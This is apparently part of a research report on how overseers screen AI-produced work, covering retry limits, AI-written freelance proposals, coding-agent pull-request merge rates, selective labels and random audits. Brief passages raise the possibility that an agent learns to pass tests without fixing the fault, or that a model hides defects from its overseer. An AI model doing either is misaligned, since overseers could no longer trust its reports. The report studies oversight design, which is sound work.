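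The case for a strict limit on retries is weaker when the agent learns from a rejection. In the example, an accepted retry at a hard task has a 33% chance of being correct. If reading the failed test raised the agent's success rate on hard tasks from 5% to 30%, that chance would rise to 80%, and more retries would be worth allowing. There is little evidence on how much agents learn from rejections. In early experiments by Meir and colleagues, moving on to other problems worked better than showing the model its previous wrong answer. An agent can also learn from a failed test how to pass without fixing the fault, which would raise the false-accept rate.

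A limit on attempts works only if the overseer can count them. An operator with its own copy of the tests can make a hundred attempts in private and submit the one that passes. The overseer sees a first attempt, but the output is no more likely to be correct than any other that took a hundred tries. To prevent this, the overseer has to keep some tests hidden and limit how often each operator can run them.

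## Hiring and code review: AI-made submissions before human screens

A tailored cover letter can help employers screen freelancers because it takes time to write, and capable workers are more willing to spend that time. Education plays the same role in Spence's model. A language model can now write such a letter in seconds. Two studies of Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers bid for them, measure how the value of these letters changed.

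### Tailored letters before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs with bids between $30 and $250. They used a language model to grade how closely proposals fitted the job post, for about 960,000 proposals from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and about 670,000 from afterwards. Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the same increase was worth a $14.85 cut.

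Tailoring also stopped predicting good work. In the earlier period, each extra point on the 18-point scale was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the chosen worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, the link was close to zero.

The text of a proposal seems to have mattered mainly as a sign of effort. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application sent more tailored proposals, though most workers spent less than two minutes. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the most tailored tended to come from workers who had spent the least time. Time spent still predicted five-star work, but employers can't see how long a worker spent.

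Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the April 2023 launch of that tool, which drafts a letter with one click and was available only to workers on the more expensive membership plans. Their data cover 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months. By comparing workers with and without access, they estimated that access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations and that using the tool raised it by about 1.3. Workers who had previously sent generic letters improved most, so letters became less useful for telling workers apart.

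The evidence on employers' response is weaker because it compares the months before and after the launch, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private chats with the employer) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. For letters written with the tool, the link to callbacks fell by 70%. It also fell by 36% for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't see who had used it.

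Employers who had hired before the launch discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't. Employers also paid more attention to workers' reputation scores, whose link to callbacks strengthened by 22%. Qian and Yu's model predicts this shift toward past records, which favors established workers over newcomers.

### A simulated market without useful letters

The loss of information doesn't by itself show that employers hired worse workers. To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

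Price explains part of the change. More able workers tend to have slightly higher costs, so they find it harder to compete when employers choose mainly on price. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost are hired 24% less often, compared with 15% for equally able workers with the lowest costs. Employers are about as well off as before, because they get worse work but pay about 5% less for it.

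The simulation is an extreme case, since real proposals kept more than half of their value to employers. It also assumes that the same workers keep applying, so the drop in ability comes from a worse filter and from price competition, not from adverse selection. If able workers with good offers elsewhere responded by leaving the website, the pool would also get worse, and employers would lose more than in the simulation.

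Cui and colleagues saw no clear change in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed during the first five months. Reputation scores may have made up for some of the lost information. But they are probably a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. The completion rate also doesn't measure how well workers did the jobs.

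### When AI makes experts easier to identify

AI can also make a written pitch more informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments from 2023 in which 343 people wrote job applications or pitches for a new business. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience read the pitches and estimated the probability that each writer had relevant experience. They knew which pitches were written with ChatGPT.

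On average, ChatGPT made the evaluators 4% to 9% less accurate on logarithmic measures, while their squared error hardly changed (0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it). Evaluators mostly became less sure of themselves, which helps explain the difference. With ChatGPT, the share of judgments that were confident and right fell from 22% to 19%, and the share that were confident and wrong fell from 17% to 16%. Evaluators were also willing to pay 6% to 9% more for further evidence, such as a background check.

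The evaluators were not good judges even without ChatGPT. Answering "50%" every time would have given a squared error of 0.25, which is lower than theirs with or without ChatGPT. If they had accepted every writer they rated above 60%, they would have accepted 36% of the experts and 32% of the non-experts.

On one logarithmic measure, ChatGPT raised evaluators' errors by about 19% for writers from English-speaking countries but lowered them by about 16% for writers from non-English-speaking countries. The difference on a second measure was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

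Whether AI makes screening more or less accurate depends on how much more it helps experts than non-experts. Suppose experts' pitches score 6 on average and non-experts' score 4, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. An evaluator who accepts scores above 5 accepts 84% of experts and 16% of non-experts. AI then raises scores by an average of 1.5 points in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in individual gains. The evaluator can raise the threshold to 6.5 to allow for the average gain, but can't correct for the individual differences. The filter now accepts 76% of experts and 24% of non-experts.

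To make up for the added variation, AI has to raise experts' scores by at least 0.83 points more than non-experts' scores. If it adds 3 points for experts and 1.5 for non-experts, a threshold halfway between the groups accepts 89% of experts and 11% of non-experts.

Cowgill and colleagues prove a more general version of this result using the covariance between expertise and the boost from AI, which is positive when experts gain more than non-experts. AI improves accuracy if the covariance is far enough above zero. It can also improve accuracy if the covariance is far enough below zero, because a weak pitch could then indicate an expert, but they consider this unlikely in practice. They estimate a covariance of −0.034 for writers from English-speaking countries and 0.056 for writers from other countries. One possible reason is that a fluent non-expert can keep questioning ChatGPT until the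 pitch sounds right, while someone with weaker English needs to know the subject to get a convincing result.

An overseer of coding agents could ask for evidence that AI makes easier to produce mainly when the work is good. For example, an agent can easily write a polished description of any patch, but a short program that reproduces the original fault is probably harder to produce if the fault isn't real.

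### Choosing among AI systems of hidden quality

Buyers of AI services also have to screen the systems. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make 30 judgments each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each judgment themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, or "lemons", were right 15% of the time.

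Some participants saw an accuracy score for each system, but a third of the lemons had scores as high as the good systems did. The scores helped people avoid lemons but didn't change how often they delegated. When six of the ten systems were lemons, ruling out those with low scores raised the chance of picking a good system from 40% to 67%, and participants who saw the scores earned more than those who didn't. When nine were lemons, the scores made no clear difference to earnings.

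Even when participants could identify the one good AI system with certainty, they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and missed cases where AI would have helped.

### Merge rates for AI-written code

Open-source projects keep public records of the pull requests that coding agents submit. A pull request is a proposed code change that a maintainer can merge, close or leave open. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 33,596 pull requests from AIDev, a dataset of work by five coding agents. Maintainers had merged 71.5% of them. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examined the 8,106 bug fixes in the same data.

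| Agent | Pull requests | Share merged | Share of bug fixes merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 82% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 68% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 57% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 43% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 42% |

Codex accounts for almost two thirds of the pull requests, and without it the overall merge rate would be 51%. Maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes, and 55% of changes meant to speed up a program. The data date from 2025, so they are a poor guide to how well these agents work now.

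Codex's high merge rate doesn't necessarily mean it wrote better code. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found that the median time to a decision on resolved pull requests was less than an hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot. They also point out that the AIDev dataset doesn't distinguish between work that agents submitted on their own and work that a person told them to submit. A developer who reads an agent's code before opening a pull request has already done some of the screening, and the dataset doesn't record the code the developer threw away.

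The operator and the overseer may often be the same person. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* describes a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology, which covered 25,264 agent pull requests. In 78.9% of them, a single developer reviewed, corrected and merged the agent's work. If that developer also started the agent, no separate operator could hide a defect from the overseer, although the model might still hide one. Merge rates for such projects are therefore weak evidence of how strangers respond to a filter.

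Raida and Hou found similar merge rates whether one person handled the pull request (81.2%) or several did (80.3%). Developers working alone mostly dealt with new features, while groups mostly dealt with bug fixes, so the similar rates don't show that extra reviewers make no difference.

### Why maintainers turn pull requests down

Pull requests are often rejected without anyone judging the code. Ehsani and colleagues read 600 rejected pull requests, balanced across the five agents. Of these, 38% were closed without meaningful review, 23% duplicated other pull requests, 17% failed automated tests or builds, and 4% added features that the maintainers didn't want. Reviewers had found the code wrong or incomplete in only about 6%.

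Alam and colleagues found more technical problems in a sample of 326 bug fixes that maintainers had closed without merging. About 39% had failed tests, didn't build or deploy properly, or were wrong or incomplete. In 22% of cases, another pull request had already fixed the bug. The reasons varied greatly by agent. Failed tests accounted for 55% of Codex's closed fixes, while 54% of Devin's were closed after a period of inactivity.

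These findings are a problem for an overseer who wants to charge operators for each rejection. The charge can deter bad submissions if rejections mostly reflect quality, but if many reflect duplicated work or a lack of reviewers, it also penalizes operators whose code was fine and may drive them away. The overseer could limit the charge to outputs that someone has checked and found faulty.

Nachuma and Zibran also studied 60 pull requests in detail, half of them merged. In all 30 merged ones, reviewers gave specific feedback and the agent made changes that satisfied them. This happened in only two of the 30 unmerged ones. Agents can therefore sometimes use a rejection to improve their work, though reviewers may have given feedback mainly on code that was already promising.

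### The selective-labels problem

A merge rate can't show whether the pool of submissions has got worse, because it also depends on the filter. Suppose 60% of submissions are good, and maintainers accept 90% of good ones and 20% of bad ones. They merge 62% of submissions, and 87% of what they merge is good. Later, only 40% of submissions are good, and tired maintainers accept 95% of good ones and 40% of bad ones. The merge rate is still 62%, but only 61% of merged submissions are good.

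To tell these situations apart, the overseer needs to know the quality of both the outputs it accepted and the ones it rejected. Usually it learns only the quality of the accepted ones. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem.

Galdin and Silbert face the same problem, since they can see how well workers did only if employers hired them. Before ChatGPT, an employer who chose someone with a generic proposal may have had another reason to expect good work. Tailoring would then predict success less well among hired workers than among all applicants, so Galdin and Silbert think they probably underestimated its original value. This bias is unlikely to explain why the link between tailoring and success later vanished, because the bias should have shrunk once employers relied less on proposals, making the link look stronger. Cowgill and colleagues avoid the problem because they knew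 the true experience of every writer, including the ones evaluators rated poorly.

Information about accepted code is incomplete too. Raida and Hou's data don't cover later bug fixes or reverts, which are changes that undo merged code. Nachuma and Zibran didn't use reverts as a main measure of quality because a project may undo a change for reasons unrelated to defects, such as a redesign. Reverts also miss faults that nobody has found. A merge doesn't prove quality either, since maintainers in METR's study rejected many human patches that their projects had merged.

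### Restrictions and the contributors who leave

An overseer with too many submissions may limit them. Freelancer.com allows 6 bids a month on its free plan, 50 on a $4.99 plan and 100 on an $8.95 plan. Cui and colleagues suggest that these limits may explain why applications didn't surge after the AI tool's launch. A limit works somewhat like a fee for each submission, because a worker who uses a bid on an unsuitable job can't use it on a better one.

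Limits may not have been enough in the longer run. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 17 applications per job after ChatGPT's release, up from 12 before, but a smaller share of the applications they received. A good application can therefore fail because the employer never reads it.

Stronger restrictions can improve the pool's average quality and still drive away good contributors. For example, a software project that pays for reports of security flaws (a bug bounty) might receive 100 reports a month, 10 of which describe real flaws. After it stops paying, it might receive 20 reports, 6 of them real. The share of real reports would rise from 10% to 30%, and the staff would have far less to read, but the project would no longer hear about 4 real flaws a month. Professional researchers are especially likely to leave because they can look for flaws in software whose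 makers still pay, while people who use the project's software may keep reporting for free.

The project could prohibit AI-written reports instead, but it would have trouble enforcing the rule because, as Cui and colleagues note, tools for detecting AI-written text are unreliable. People who obey the rule would stop using AI or stop submitting, while those willing to hide their use of AI would carry on. If the people who hide it also check their reports less carefully, the rule would cause adverse selection.

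An overseer has to count good submissions, including the ones it rejected, to find out whether good contributors have left. If they have, it may need to pay more or reject fewer good submissions. If they have stayed and bad submissions have multiplied, it may need to charge for submissions instead.

### Checking rejected work at random

The most direct way to measure the pool is to thoroughly check random samples of both accepted and rejected outputs. The table gives a made-up example of a project that does this twice, a year apart.

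| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Accepted | 600 | 800 |
| Good share of accepted outputs | 80% | 75% |
| Good share of rejected outputs | 15% | 10% |
| Estimated number of good submissions | 540 | 720 |
| Good share of the pool | 54% | 36% |

Someone who looked only at accepted outputs would see quality fall by 5 percentage points, but the good share of all submissions has fallen from 54% to 36%. It fell because bad submissions have risen from 460 to 1,280, while good ones have risen only from 540 to 720. The increase in good submissions suggests that good contributors have not left on balance.

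The audits also show that the filter has become stricter. Its false-accept rate has fallen from 26% to 16%, which has hidden much of the decline in the pool. But its true-accept rate has also fallen, from 89% to 83%, and the overseer now rejects 120 good outputs, up from 60.

Small audits give imprecise estimates. If the first audit checked 100 of the 400 rejected outputs and found 15 good ones, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way, so the 400 could include anywhere from about 30 to 90 good outputs. Reviewers should also not know which outputs the filter rejected, since that could influence their judgment.

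Auditing is harder in hiring, because an employer can't observe the work of someone it didn't hire. It could give a few randomly chosen rejected applicants a small paid job. Galdin and Silbert similarly suggest that employers who can no longer rely on written applications do more short-term hiring and learn about workers on the job.

### Varying the threshold at random

If a filter scores each output, the overseer can test its threshold by secretly lowering it for a random sample of submissions. For example, a filter that normally accepts scores above 80 might accept scores above 70 for one in ten submissions, chosen at random. If 60% of the extra outputs it accepts turn out to be good, the usual threshold is rejecting more good work than bad between 70 and 80. Economists similarly use price changes to measure the cost of marginal insurance buyers. The overseer would need an audit to learn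 about outputs that score below 70.

An overseer can measure the filter's errors by secretly changing its threshold, but operators can't respond to a change they don't know about. To measure their response, the overseer has to announce different thresholds to randomly chosen groups of operators. Suppose the group with the lenient threshold submits 1,000 outputs, 500 of them good, and an equally large group with the strict threshold submits 850, 380 of them good. The strict threshold has caused adverse selection, because it has kept away 120 good outputs and only 30 bad ones.

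As with random changes to a submission fee, the overseer would need to audit rejected outputs in both groups. The experiment also has to last long enough for operators to learn how often their work passes and to find other clients. It works only if operators can't switch groups, for example by opening a second account to get the lenient threshold.
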